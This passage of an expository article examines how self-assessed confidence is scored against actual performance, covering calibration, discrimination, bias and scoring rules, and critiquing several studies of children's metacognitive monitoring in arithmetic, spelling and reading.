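# Scoring self-assessed confidence against actual performance: predictive and postdictive judgments

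## What is judged, when it is judged, and what it is scored against

Self-assessed confidence is a person's statement of how likely they are to succeed at something, or to have just succeeded at it. Psychologists, teachers and weather services collect such statements and score them against what happened. Psychologists study the subject as part of metacognition, which Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, describes as the skills people use to plan their mental efforts, identify their errors and accept or reject their own conclusions. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow asked for confidence ratings in the 1880s. Another early researcher, Henmon, found that confidence and accuracy rise together on the whole but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote this conclusion and think later research largely supports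 it.

A person can score well by knowing the subject, by knowing the limits of their knowledge, or by habitually answering confidently when the questions happen to be easy. Most of the difficulty is in telling which of these produced the score.

The accuracy of these judgments matters because people, especially learners, act on them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, showed 33 students pairs of unrelated words for ten seconds each and asked after every pair whether they wanted to study it again before the test. For half the pairs, the students also moved a slider between 0 (sure to forget) and 100 (sure to remember). They tended to choose the pairs they had rated low. The rank correlation between rating and restudy choice, which can range from −1 to +1, averaged −0.56. Yet the ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with later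 recall, so the students were basing their restudy choices on rather weak information about their own memory.

In *A short‐term longitudinal study linking adolescents' metacognition, learning, and social friendship networks* (van Loon and Laninga‐Wijnen, 2025), 136 Swiss seventh-graders learned the meanings of Japanese characters, rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale, and picked characters to restudy. Three months later, 117 of them did the task again with new characters. Pupils who restudied the characters they had been unsure of scored higher in this second session, but in the first session the link was not significant. Familiarity with the task may explain the change, though the correlation cannot show that restudying raised the scores.

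Listeners also act on confidence. In the two experiments of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), witnesses lost more credibility for errors they had been confident about. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and concluded that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well that particular witness's confidence has matched their accuracy.

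Children are apparently slower than adults to take into account whether a speaker's past confidence was justified. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (2014), a paper on whom preschoolers trust, describes an earlier experiment with two witnesses who each got one fact right and one wrong. One witness spoke confidently both times, the other only when she was right. Both then gave further testimony with equal confidence. Adults believed the witness whose earlier confidence had matched her accuracy. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who had always sounded sure, as did adults whom the experimenters had kept mentally busy.

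### Before or after, one item or the whole test

Fleming (2023) notes in *Metacognition and Confidence* that a student can judge herself while revising for an exam, just before going in, and on the way home. A judgment she states before attempting the exam is predictive (also called prospective). One she states after the attempt, but before she knows the result, is postdictive (also called retrospective). Before the exam she can go on how familiar the topic feels and how she usually does; afterwards she also remembers where she got stuck.

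People predict their memory for something more accurately if they wait a while after studying it than if they predict at once, according to the review by Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*. Fleming and Lau suggest that this is because, after a delay, the learner has to consult long-term memory, which is presumably more informative about the later test. They also warn that many of the classic results in this field rest on a correlation that a person's general level of confidence can distort.

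Asking for a prediction can also change the performance being predicted. When Liu and colleagues tested students, the students asked to restudy 48% of the pairs when they had to use the slider and 40% when they did not. They also remembered slightly fewer of the rated pairs (41%) than of the unrated pairs (45%). A postdictive judgment is made after the answer, so it cannot change that answer, but it may well affect the next one.

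A judgment can cover a single item ("this answer is right") or a whole test ("I got about 75%"). The whole-test estimate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Fleming and Lau note that someone who rates their own memory highly and then does badly may be reluctant to give themselves a poor mark or may be unaware of their own forgetting, and that a single rating is not enough to tell which. Judgments on each item at least let a researcher check whether confidence was higher on the items that turned out right.

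The form of the answer also affects how it can be scored. Some researchers offer categories, such as "correct", "don't know" and "incorrect", while others use a numbered rating scale or ask for a percentage. Anyone can check a stated 70% against the share of answers rated 70% that are right, but a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment that produced it. Someone who gives mostly high ratings may therefore be overconfident or may just read the labels generously. A "don't know" commits the person to neither success nor failure, so no outcome can contradict it, and whoever designs the score has to decide how to count it.

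For scoring purposes, a forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain has made a predictive judgment, and the outcome is whether it rains. Fleming, however, reserves "confidence" for beliefs about one's own judgments and actions, and uses "certainty" for beliefs about anything else, including rain.

### Calibration, discrimination and bias

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of success. A quiz player is well calibrated if she is right on eight in ten of the answers she says she is 80% sure of, and on six in ten of those she says she is 60% sure of.

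Discrimination, also called resolution, relative accuracy or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence separates the items they get right from those they get wrong. It is perfect if, for example, they give 70% confidence to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one, and absent if their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right.

Bias is mean confidence minus mean performance. Someone who averages 85% confidence and gets 70% of the answers right has a bias of +15 points and is overconfident. If the average confidence had been 60%, the bias would be −10 points, which is underconfidence.

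A person who says "75%" to every question and gets three in four right has perfect calibration and zero bias, but no discrimination, because they rate no answer as more doubtful than another. Pournaghdali and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a participant correctly estimates a total score of 75% but is mistaken about which items they got right.

Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, gives the opposite case. Someone gets 60% of a two-choice test right and assigns a probability of .90 to every right answer and .89 to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect because the ratings completely separate right answers from wrong ones. But mean confidence is just under 90%, so the bias is almost +30 points, and calibration is very poor because none of the answers rated .89 is right. Fleming and Lau use a similar example with ratings of 90% and 80%, and add that the person's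 resolution would be higher if she spread her ratings further apart. On the definition just given, it would stay the same, because every right answer already has a higher rating than every wrong one.

Zero bias does not guarantee that confidence is calibrated or that it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a man answers twenty questions, giving 90% confidence on ten and 50% on the other ten, and gets seven right in each group. His average confidence and his success rate are both 70%, so his bias is zero. Yet he is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and underconfident by 20 in the second, and his confidence gives no clue to which answers are right. Perfect calibration at every level of confidence does guarantee zero bias, because if confidence matches the success rate at each level, the averages match too.

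The example of the man with the 90s and 50s shows why calibration and bias should be separate terms, but much of the literature does not separate them. Koriat and Fleming both use the two terms for the same thing, and Pournaghdali and colleagues treat bias as the lack of calibration. Some education researchers use "calibration" to mean a hit-and-miss score, which counts how often the judgment and the outcome match.

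### What the outcome brings with it

All of these properties depend on the outcomes as well as the judgments, and the outcomes depend on how much the person knows and who chose the questions. The clearest case is a person who is purely guessing, who has no way to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, however good their self-knowledge may be in general. Fleming and Lau conclude that measured discrimination tends to rise with task performance, so the same person will look more self-aware on an easy test than on a hard one. Pournaghdali and colleagues see the same danger in comparisons of old and young people. If older people remember less, their confidence may look less informative even where their ability to judge themselves is intact.

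The choice of questions can reverse the relation between confidence and accuracy. Koriat ran 16 experiments with two-choice questions and sorted the items by how many people got them right. People were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on items that most people got right, but consistently more confident in their wrong answers on items that most people got wrong. On this evidence, the usual finding that people can tell when they are right depends largely on using test items that most people get right. Critics of overconfidence research similarly complain that experimenters favor tricky questions. In a 1991 study that Koriat cites, Gigerenzer and colleagues found strong overconfidence with questions they had picked informally and none with questions they had drawn at random.

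### Rules that reward honesty

People may adjust the confidence they state if they know it will be scored. A proper scoring rule gives them their best expected score when they state what they believe, but many reasonable-looking rules do not. Suppose a pupil states her confidence as a percentage, and her teacher adds that number to her points if her answer is right and subtracts it if her answer is wrong. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of being right, she can expect 12 points by saying 60% (60 × 0.6 minus 60 × 0.4) and 20 by saying 100%. Because she can expect more points by exaggerating, a researcher who takes her total as evidence of self-knowledge will partly be measuring how well she has understood the rule.

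A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate or hedge, but the score still depends on knowledge of the subject. A pupil who gets every sum right and reports 100% confidence each time earns the best possible score, whether or not she has examined her own certainty.

### Ana and Ben

Two invented pupils, Ana and Ben, each answer 20 sums. After each sum, they judge their answer "correct", "don't know" or "incorrect", so all their judgments are postdictive. The table shows how many answers under each judgment were right and how many were wrong.

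| Judgment | Ana: right | Ana: wrong | Ben: right | Ben: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 13 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| "Don't know" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 sums | 14 | 6 | 16 | 4 |

Ben is better at sums, by two. Who knows their own knowledge better?

Ana looks stronger to a teacher who wants pupils to recheck their doubtful work. She would recheck four sums, three of which are wrong, while Ben would recheck none and leave four errors uncorrected. But a classmate who wanted to copy an answer marked "correct" would have little reason to prefer Ana, since 13 of her 16 such answers are right, or 81%, against 80% for Ben. Ana also missed half of her own errors, and her success in spotting the rest is based on only four sums, so it could be luck. The table also doesn't show why Ben judged as he did. He may have checked all twenty answers and found each more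 likely right than wrong, or he may tick "correct" whatever the sum.

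## A three-point scale after each answer: children's arithmetic and spelling

An American and a Belgian research team have asked several hundred schoolchildren to answer a question, judge their answer straight away, and go on to the next one, as Ana and Ben did. Both teams gave every judgment 2, 1 or 0 points and used each child's average to measure how well the child monitors their own work. They call this average "calibration", but it counts judgments as hits or misses, with half credit for the middle rating.

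### Quick verdicts on finished sums

Rinne and Mazzocco (2014), in *Knowing Right From Wrong In Mental Arithmetic Judgments*, followed 190 American children from Grade 5 to Grade 8, roughly ages ten to fourteen. Once a year, each child looked at 56 completed arithmetic problems, such as 25 + 50 = 75, and judged whether each answer was right or wrong. The examiner snapped their fingers to hurry the child along. Forty of the problems were easy, such as 40 − 20 = 20. The other sixteen had larger numbers or a printed answer close to the correct one, such as 13 × 4 = 47.

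After each verdict the child said whether they were "positively sure", "kind of sure" or "not sure" of it. The pilot version offered only "sure" and "not sure", but many children replied "kind of sure" anyway, so the researchers added it. The points depended on whether the verdict was correct:

| Child's confidence | Points if the verdict was correct | Points if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| "Positively sure" | 2 | 0 |
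| "Kind of sure" | 1 | 1 |
| "Not sure" | 0 | 2 |

A child could also say "don't know" instead of giving a verdict. In that case, the researchers didn't ask for a confidence rating and left the sum out of the child's average. On average, this happened with only 2.66 of the 56 sums.

The children judged 80% of the sums correctly in Grade 5 and 85% in Grade 8. Those who judged more sums correctly also had higher confidence scores, but Rinne and Mazzocco did not treat this as evidence of self-knowledge. They point out that children in every group were "positively sure" most of the time, and that a child who is nearly always sure will score higher simply by being right more often.

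To avoid this problem, Rinne and Mazzocco also analyzed the verdicts one by one, controlling for whether each was correct. Scores were still lower on hard sums and still rose from Grade 7 to Grade 8, when accuracy had leveled off. They conclude that monitoring may take longer to develop than arithmetic of this difficulty. But more than four in five verdicts were correct, and greater confidence in a correct verdict always brings more points, so children who had only become more confident in every verdict would show the same rise. Because the analysis estimated a single effect of grade for correct and incorrect verdicts together, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

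Accuracy alone does less to explain the results for children with a mathematics learning disability, the 16 who had consistently scored below the 11th percentile on a standard mathematics test. They were "positively sure" of most of their wrong verdicts, while children in the other groups were sure of their errors much less often. Children who were weak in mathematics but scored above that cutoff did not differ from typical achievers once the analysis had allowed for correctness. The group with the disability was small, and Rinne and Mazzocco urge caution about its results.

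Their central result was that a child's Grade 5 confidence score predicted how many more correct verdicts the child gave in Grade 8 than in Grade 5. The partial correlation between score and gain was .25 after allowing for the child's Grade 5 accuracy, sex, intelligence, mathematics achievement group and executive function (the ability to control attention and switch between rules). A child whose average confidence score was a tenth of a point higher gained about 0.7 more correct verdicts out of 56.

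Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that children who notice their errors direct their effort better and learn more from correction, though they did not measure either. In a second analysis, which complicates this explanation, they replaced the average score with separate figures for how often each child was "kind of sure" or "not sure" of correct verdicts, and "positively sure" or "kind of sure" of wrong ones. Children who were often "not sure" improved less, whether or not the verdicts they doubted were correct. Since the scheme gives full points for being "not sure" of a wrong verdict, well-placed doubt cannot explain this part of the prediction.

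The link between confidence and gains may come from knowledge of arithmetic. With only two possible verdicts, a child who guesses will be right about half the time, so a count of correct verdicts does not separate guesses from sums the child knew. Confidence ratings can separate them to some extent. A ten-year-old who is right and sure probably knows more arithmetic than one who is right and unsure, even if both gave the same number of correct verdicts. Self-monitoring may still play a part, because being "kind of sure" of wrong verdicts also went with smaller gains, and the child's overall rate of "kind of sure" was a poorer substitute for this figure.

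### "Correct", "incorrect" or "did not know"

Bellon, Fias and De Smedt (2020), in *Metacognition across domains*, adapted the method for younger children to test whether monitoring one's own work is a single general skill or a separate one for each school subject. They gave 147 Flemish third-graders, aged eight to nine, 60 single-digit additions and multiplications and 60 spelling items. For each item, the child chose on a screen between two answers to a calculation or two ways to fill the gap in a Dutch word (one *f* or two in *koffie*). A second group of 77 children, a year younger, did 30 items of each kind.

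After each answer, the child pressed a key for "correct", "incorrect" or "did not know", each with its own smiley. A judgment that matched the result earned 2 points, a mismatch earned 0, and "did not know" earned 1. Among third-graders, the average score correlated at .84 with accuracy on the same sums and at .91 with accuracy on the same spelling items. Among second-graders, the correlations were .74 and .89.

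This scheme fits Ana's and Ben's sheets because they used the same three answers. Ana has 15 matches (13 right answers she judged "correct" and 2 wrong ones she judged "incorrect"), worth 30 points, and two "don't know" answers, worth 2 points in total. Ben has 16 matches, worth 32. Both have 32 points for 20 sums, an average of 1.6, although Ana caught two of her errors and Ben caught none.

### How much of the score is accuracy

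A child who presses "correct" every time gets 2 points for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, so their average score is twice their accuracy. If a whole class did this without ever examining an answer, the correlation between score and accuracy would be 1, which is higher than the correlations of .84 and .91.

The formula can be split to show where the points come from. Give each "did not know" one doubt point and each "incorrect" two. Then

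average score = 2 × accuracy + (doubt points on wrong answers − doubt points on right answers) ÷ number of items.

Ana's accuracy of 70% gives her 1.4. She placed 5 doubt points on her wrong answers and 1 on a right answer, and the difference of 4, divided by 20 sums, adds 0.2. Ben gets 1.6 from his accuracy and nothing from his judgments. Only the second part of the score depends on the child's judgments, and it can never exceed twice the error rate, so a child with 90% accuracy starts from 1.8 and can add at most 0.2.

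Results from the same group confirm that the second part is small. *Adjusting to errors in arithmetic* (2024) reports on Flemish children who solved multiplication problems in second grade and again a year later, choosing between "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" after each one. Average accuracy was .83 in second grade and .91 in third, and the average scores were 1.74 and 1.86. Doubling the accuracy gives 1.66 and 1.82, so the children's judgments added only about 0.08 and 0.04. (The subtraction is rough because the children judged their answers only in the second half of the task.)

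Because accuracy was built into their score, Bellon and colleagues advised readers to rely mainly on two standardized tests with different questions, a timed arithmetic test and a dictation. Among the third-graders, the arithmetic score correlated .38 with the timed test and the spelling score .66 with the dictation. Even with different questions, the formula can produce these correlations indirectly, because children who do well on the computer's sums tend to do well on other sums, and the score consists mostly of accuracy on the computer's sums. The published correlations control only for intellectual ability. Testing whether the judgments add anything would also require controlling for accuracy on the computer task.

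Bellon and colleagues found a correlation of .42 between third-graders' monitoring scores in arithmetic and spelling, after controlling for intellectual ability and both standardized tests. The results were the same when they controlled for accuracy on the computer tasks instead of the standardized tests. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score reflects something besides knowledge of the subject. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring*, a 2026 article, cites the correlation as a sign that monitoring may be partly a stable trait.

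Differences in caution could also produce a correlation between the two subjects, even if no child could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A cautious child with 90% accuracy might say "did not know" to one answer in five, chosen at random. Most of these doubts would fall on right answers, lowering the child's average score by 0.16 points (0.2 × 0.9 minus 0.2 × 0.1). If the child were equally cautious in spelling, that score would fall too.

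Among the second-graders, Bellon and colleagues found no significant correlation between monitoring in arithmetic and monitoring in spelling (.14), and they conclude that a general monitoring skill emerges between the ages of seven and nine. The second-grade group was about half the size of the other group and answered half as many items, so its scores were noisier, which weakens correlations. The two groups also consisted of different children, so the study did not track how any child's monitoring changed with age.

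The Leuven researchers have also used the scale in other studies. *More than number sense* (2019) found that 127 second-graders' judgments of their own answers predicted their arithmetic beyond what their executive function and skill at comparing numbers predicted. *Metacognition counts too*, a 2020 doctoral dissertation, adds that monitoring also predicted arithmetic a year later and that mathematics anxiety did not account for the link. *Too anxious to be confident* (2021) also examines whether anxiety explains the link. According to the dissertation, whether monitoring predicts progress once earlier arithmetic is held constant "needs further investigation," so it remains unclear whether Rinne and Mazzocco's finding about later gains holds for younger children.

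If noticing errors leads children to adjust, those who monitor well should be more likely to slow down or do better after a mistake. *Adjusting to errors in arithmetic* tested for this link, controlling for overall accuracy, and found none. The study had few mistakes to analyze, since 13 of the 121 third-graders made none and another 13 made only one.

One experiment avoids the problem with the score by not relying on it. In *The neural basis of metacognitive monitoring during arithmetic in the developing brain* (2020), Bellon, Fias and colleagues scanned the brains of 50 children aged nine to ten during multiplication. After some problems the children judged their answer on the three-point scale, and after others they said what color the equals sign had been. A region of the left frontal lobe was more active when they judged their answers than when they named the color. This suggests that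 asking children to judge their answers prompts some extra mental work, at least in a scanner, but it doesn't show how accurate the judgments are.

In the 2023 conference poster *Learning to Think or Thinking to Learn*, Bellon, Fias and De Smedt describe the evidence linking monitoring to arithmetic as only correlational so far and propose research into cause and effect. The University of Graz and the Leuven team are now studying children and adults, using recordings of electrical brain activity, in a project that runs until August 2027.

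### Why half credit never rewards doubt

The score depends mostly on accuracy, partly because most answers are right. The value given to the middle rating is a separate fault that harder questions would not fix.

Suppose a child believes that her answer has a chance *p* of being right. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a match be worth 1 and an uncertain answer *u*, so that in the 2/1/0 scheme *u* is one half. She can then expect the following:

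- *p* if she says "correct"
- 1 − *p* if she says "incorrect"
- *u* if she says "unsure"

"Unsure" is better than "correct" only if *u* is greater than *p*, and better than "incorrect" only if *u* is greater than 1 − *p*, so it is the best answer only when *p* lies between 1 − *u* and *u*. When *u* is one half, no value of *p* meets both conditions. A child who thinks her chances are exactly even can expect the same score from all three answers, and at any other level of belief "unsure" is worse than one of the others. On the original scale, a child who is 70% sure can expect 1.4 points if she says "correct" and only 1 if she says "unsure".

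The children in these studies probably knew nothing about the points, so it's unlikely that many hid their doubts to get a better score. But researchers then rank the children by their scores, and being more careful can lower a child's score. If Ben had marked ten of his sums "don't know", including all four of his errors, he could have found every mistake by rechecking those ten. But his average would have fallen from 1.6 to 1.5, because the ten remaining sums would have earned 20 points and the doubtful ones 10.

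Raising *u* would make "unsure" the best answer for more children. At 0.6, it is the best answer for a child who thinks the chance of being correct is between 40% and 60%, and at 0.75, between 25% and 75%. But a higher value also distorts the scores. At 0.75, a child who says "unsure" to everything averages 0.75, more than a child who says "correct" to everything and is right 70% of the time. Choosing *u* in effect sets how doubtful a child should be before saying "unsure", and it would be fairer to tell the children what that level is. One way to avoid the choice is to ask for a percentage and use a proper scoring rule such as the quadratic score.

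The labels in the American scheme make the problem worse. On the same scale, "positively sure" earns *p* on average, "kind of sure" earns one half whether or not the answer is correct, and "not sure" earns 1 − *p*. These are the values that "correct", "did not know" and "incorrect" respectively earn in the Belgian scheme. The formula therefore scores a child who is "kind of sure" as if she had no idea, and one who is "not sure" as if she were sure she was wrong.

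Under this scoring, a child can expect a higher score from saying "not sure" only if *p* is below one half. But each sum allowed just two verdicts, so a child who thought one was probably wrong could have given the other. *p* would therefore be below one half mostly for verdicts the child regretted a moment after giving them, which may well happen when an adult is snapping their fingers. On the original scale, a child who knows she is guessing can expect an average of 1 whether she says "not sure" every time or "positively sure" every time.

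The low value of "kind of sure" also affects the comparison between boys and girls. Girls gave this answer 11.72 times a year on average and boys 8.44 times. Rinne and Mazzocco found that, with correctness held constant, boys were more likely than girls to get the full 2 points for a verdict but less likely to get at least 1, largely because they chose the extreme answers more often. If, say, 70% of the "kind of sure" verdicts were correct, each would have earned 0.4 points more on average as "positively sure". The girls' extra 3.28 such answers would then have lowered their score by about 1.3 of a possible 112 points, a small loss due entirely to how they used the scale.

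### Five ways to treat an uncertain answer

Researchers can give uncertain answers half credit, drop them, count them as if the child had said "incorrect" or "correct", or report them separately. The table applies the first four treatments to Ana's two "don't know" answers. Bias here is the share of sums judged right minus the share that were right.

| Treatment of "don't know" | Ana's judgments that match | Ana's bias |
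|---|---|---|
| Drop | 15 of 18 (83%) | +17 points |
| Half credit | 16 of 20 (80%) | +15 points |
| Count as "incorrect" | 16 of 20 (80%) | +10 points |
| Count as "correct" | 16 of 20 (80%) | +20 points |

Ben never said "don't know", so he has 80% matches and a bias of +20 points however those answers are treated. Ana's share of matches changes only when her two uncertain answers are dropped, because one was right and the other wrong. Her bias ranges from half of Ben's to the same as his, depending only on the treatment.

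Dropping the uncertain answers makes Ana look better than Ben, which seems fair, but it would also give 100% to a pupil who says "don't know" to everything except the easiest sum. A score that leaves out uncertain answers should therefore be reported with the share of answers it covers. The omission did little harm in Rinne and Mazzocco's study, because the children said "don't know" to fewer than one sum in twenty.

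When children often choose the middle answer, the way it is scored can determine whether they appear underconfident or overconfident. Mirandola, Ciriello and colleagues (2018), in *Metacognitive Monitoring of Text Comprehension*, gave 245 Italian pupils in Grades 3 to 8 two texts to read, with 12 multiple-choice questions on each. After the test, the pupils marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers calculated bias twice for the 218 pupils without reading difficulties. In the first calculation, bias was −.09 in primary school and −.15 in secondary school, so both groups were underconfident. In the second, they counted "unsure" as "correct", reasoning that only pupils who marked an answer "incorrect" had shown awareness of a likely error. Bias was then +.22 in primary school and +.15 in secondary school, so both groups were overconfident.

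Mirandola and colleagues describe the first version as leaving out the unsure answers. Their formula, though, takes the number of answers a pupil marked as correct and subtracts the number the pupil got right on the whole test, including those marked unsure. An "unsure" therefore has the same effect as an "incorrect". The two versions differ by about 30 points in both groups, which is the share of answers the pupils marked unsure.

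The two versions also give different results for which group judges itself better. The older pupils score further from zero than the younger ones in the first version, but closer to zero in the second. Mirandola and colleagues conclude that the older pupils are better calibrated, which is true only if "unsure" counts as "correct".

They also published enough averages to estimate the bias if the unsure answers had actually been dropped. In primary school, pupils gave a definite judgment on about 69% of the questions. They marked about 84% of those answers as correct, and about 68% were right, so the bias would have been roughly +16 points. The same answers therefore give a bias of −9, +16 or +22 points, depending on how the unsure answers are treated.

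They also use a measure they call accurate estimation, which gives no credit for uncertain answers (*u* = 0). It is the share of all answers that a pupil correctly marked as right or wrong, and it was 47% in primary school and 53% in secondary school. To maximize this score, a pupil should never admit to being unsure. The older pupils' higher figure may also partly reflect better reading, since they got 76% of the questions right and the younger ones 67%.

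Reporting "unsure" ratings separately for right and wrong answers is safer. Mirandola and colleagues did this for right answers, of which primary pupils marked 62% correct, 8% incorrect and 30% unsure. The other averages imply that these pupils were also unsure about roughly a third of their wrong answers, so an "unsure" rating was a very weak indication of whether an answer was right. The older pupils seem to have matched their "unsure" ratings to wrong answers better, but their published percentages add up to only 96, so the same calculation is less reliable for them.

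Reporting separate averages for right and wrong answers can also favor the children. In *Adjusting to errors in arithmetic*, the second-graders' average score was 1.91 on right answers and 0.82 on wrong ones. If "not sure" counts as one doubt point and "incorrect" as two, they averaged 0.09 doubt points per right answer and 0.82 per wrong one. These seven- and eight-year-olds doubted their wrong answers about nine times as much as their right ones, yet their judgments raised their overall average by less than a tenth of a point.

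## The same scale before and after solving: prediction and evaluation in primary-school mathematics

Whereas the Leuven researchers had children judge only answers they had already given, Desoete and her colleagues at Ghent University had third-graders judge each task twice on the same scale, before and after solving it. *Off-line metacognition in children with mathematics learning disabilities* (Desoete, 2001) describes how their program, EPA2000 (Evaluation and Prediction Assessment), works. "Off-line" means the child judges before or after the work, not during it. Desoete calls the predictive judgment "prediction" and the postdictive one "evaluation".

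### Eighty tasks and four lights

EPA2000 has 80 tasks, ranging from first-grade to fourth-grade level. They include reading numbers, sums such as 37 + 1, one-line puzzles such as "58 is 1 more than ?", and story problems containing a number the child doesn't need. The child first looks at the tasks without solving them and clicks one of four colored lights to predict how each will go. The child then solves them without seeing the predictions, and finally rates them again on the same four lights, with both the predictions and the answers hidden.

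| Light | Points if the answer is right | Points if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely sure it will be (or is) right | 2 | 0 |
| Quite sure it will be (or is) right | 1 | 0 |
| Quite sure it will be (or is) wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Absolutely sure it will be (or is) wrong | 0 | 2 |

A child can earn up to 160 points for predictions and another 160 for evaluations. There is no light for "don't know", so an unsure child has to lean one way or the other.

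The two middle lights are a bad choice whatever the child believes. Suppose she thinks her answer has a chance *p* of being right. She can expect 2*p* points from the top light and *p* from the one below it, so "quite sure" always earns half as many points as "absolutely sure". The same is true of the two lights for a wrong answer. Under the half-credit scheme, a child who thought her chances were exactly even could admit her doubt without losing points, but here she can expect 1 point from the top light and only half a point from "quite sure".

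A child who judged all 80 tasks correctly but used only the "quite sure" lights would get 80 of the 160 points. Clicking lights at random would earn 60 points on average. Ben judged all 20 of his sums "correct" and had 16 right. He would earn 32 of 40 points if he chose "absolutely sure" every time, and 16 if he chose "quite sure".

### One child's score

Desoete illustrates the program with Helmut, a nine-year-old of average intelligence with a mathematics learning disability. He solved 51 of the 80 tasks. His predictions earned 96 points and his evaluations 85. If he had clicked the top light every time, he would have earned 102 points in each part.

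We can't tell from his totals whether he put the lights in the wrong places or just seldom dared to say he was absolutely sure. Desoete interpreted them as showing that he was weak at predicting and weaker at evaluating, and recommended that he pause to reflect after each task. Helmut then had two half-hour sessions at a rehabilitation center, twice a week for a year, which also covered his difficulties with word problems and estimation.

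How much to trust a single child's score depends on its reliability, roughly the share of the differences between children's scores that does not come from chance. Researchers usually estimate it from how consistently children score across the items. For the paper version, Desoete reports .79 for prediction and .73 for evaluation in 145 children. The first published figures for the computer version were .60 and .77, and a sample of 407 children gave .74 and .85.

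A reliability of .60 means that about 40% of the variance in scores is noise. Much of that noise cancels out in the averages of large groups, but it remains in an individual child's score. Among children with a mathematics learning disability, prediction scores had a standard deviation of about 19 points. Multiplying this by the square root of 1 − 0.60 gives a standard error of about 12 points, and a 95% range of about 23 points either way. Helmut scored 96, so his true score could be anywhere from 73 to 119. With a reliability of .74, the range is 77 to 115. Children with a mathematics disability averaged 99 on prediction and children without one averaged 126, so his true score is probably below the average for children without a disability.

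The gap between Helmut's two scores is much less certain. His prediction and evaluation scores differ by 11 points, but even with the better figures of .74 and .85, the standard error of that difference is about 12 points if the two errors are independent. The advice to work "especially" on evaluation therefore rests on a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Children with a disability, and the part played by accuracy

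Desoete compared 60 third-graders who had a mathematics learning disability with 60 who had no learning disability. Using only the prediction and evaluation scores, she could assign 83% of the children to the correct group. This is not strong evidence that poor self-monitoring is part of the disability, because the children in the first group were chosen for scoring about two standard deviations below average on mathematics tests. They would have earned fewer points than the others even if all 120 children had clicked the top light every time. The analysis allowed for differences in intelligence, reading and parents' social position, but not for the number of tasks each child solved.

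Another of her studies, with 437 children in Grades 2 and 3, found that children with only a reading disability scored about as well on prediction and evaluation as other children their age. One would also expect this of a score that depends largely on arithmetic. A better test in the same study was a comparison with younger children at the same level in mathematics. If accuracy fully explained the scores, the two groups should have scored alike, but Desoete found that they did not score alike on every measure.

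Nelson and Fyfe (2019), in *Metacognitive Monitoring and Help-Seeking Decisions on Mathematical Equivalence Problems*, controlled for accuracy directly. They gave 52 American children in Grades 1 to 3 five problems such as 5 + 9 = 4 + __. After each answer, the children rated their confidence using the four EPA2000 lights. The scoring was more lenient. A right answer earned 1, .67, .33 or 0 points, from the most confident light to the least, and a wrong answer earned the same values in reverse. Children's average scores correlated .82 with their results on a 16-item test of the same topic.

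Most of that correlation comes from the children's knowledge of the topic. But the score still predicted the test result (p = .03) when Nelson and Fyfe controlled for the children's earlier knowledge, accuracy on the five rated problems, average certainty and whether they had ever asked for a hint. With 52 children and five rated problems, this is a modest result, but the Leuven correlations with standardized tests had no such controls.

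### What a child knows afterwards

A child who has just solved a task can also base her judgment on how the work went. She knows which method she used, and she may have noticed a slip, such as writing 24 for 42, that she could not have taken into account when predicting. Helmut got "58 is 1 less than ?" right and "58 is 1 more than ?" wrong, though the two may have looked just the same to him.

Two longitudinal studies suggest that children learn to use this extra information as they grow older. Garrett, Mazzocco and Baker (2006) followed 17 children with a mathematics disability and 179 without one from Grade 2 to Grade 4. The children became better at evaluating their answers, but not at predicting which problems they would solve.

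Bayard, van Loon and colleagues, in *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, found the same pattern in a memory task. They tested 305 Swiss second- and fourth-graders and, a year later, the 274 who were still available. The children saw 12 or 16 Japanese characters for five seconds each, paired with pictures of their meanings. After a minute on another task, they looked at each character without its picture and rated on a seven-point thermometer how sure they were of finding the right picture later. Then they chose among four pictures for each character and rated how sure they were of their choice.

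Bayard and colleagues measured discrimination by subtracting a child's average rating on wrong answers from the average on right ones. Across both years the difference was 0.80 points for predictive ratings and 1.32 for postdictive ones. Discrimination improved over the year only for the postdictive ratings. The children also recognized more characters the second time (62% against 45% in the younger group), and discrimination tends to rise with performance. But better performance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have helped the predictive ratings as well. Practice with the task doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Bayard and colleagues compared the children with 144 others who took the test only once, and attributed most of the postdictive improvement to normal development.

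Postdictive ratings have less of an advantage over predictive ones in EPA2000. Children without a learning disability averaged 126 points for prediction and 128 for evaluation, and children with a mathematics disability averaged 99 and 102. One reason may be that accuracy makes up so much of both scores. Another may be that children can't see their answers when they evaluate them. A child who can't remember what she wrote has to judge from the task alone, much as she did when predicting. Bayard and colleagues, by contrast, left the chosen picture on the screen, framed in red, while the child rated it.

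Solving a problem helps children judge their answer only if something feels wrong when the answer is wrong. In 5 + 9 = 4 + __, many children add every number and write 18, or add the first two and write 14. They add correctly, so nothing feels wrong. The children in Nelson and Fyfe's study got 47% of the problems right, and marked three-quarters of their wrong answers with one of the two lights for a right answer. *Persistent consequences of atypical early number concepts*, which used evaluation questions from the study by Garrett and colleagues, reports a similar pattern for errors that few children make. On an item about the largest three-digit number, 48% of the second-graders who had made such an error said they were "sure" of their answer. A year later the share was 60%, in a smaller group. The children who still make an unusual error in third grade may be mainly those who believe it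 is correct.

### Why the two scores should stay apart

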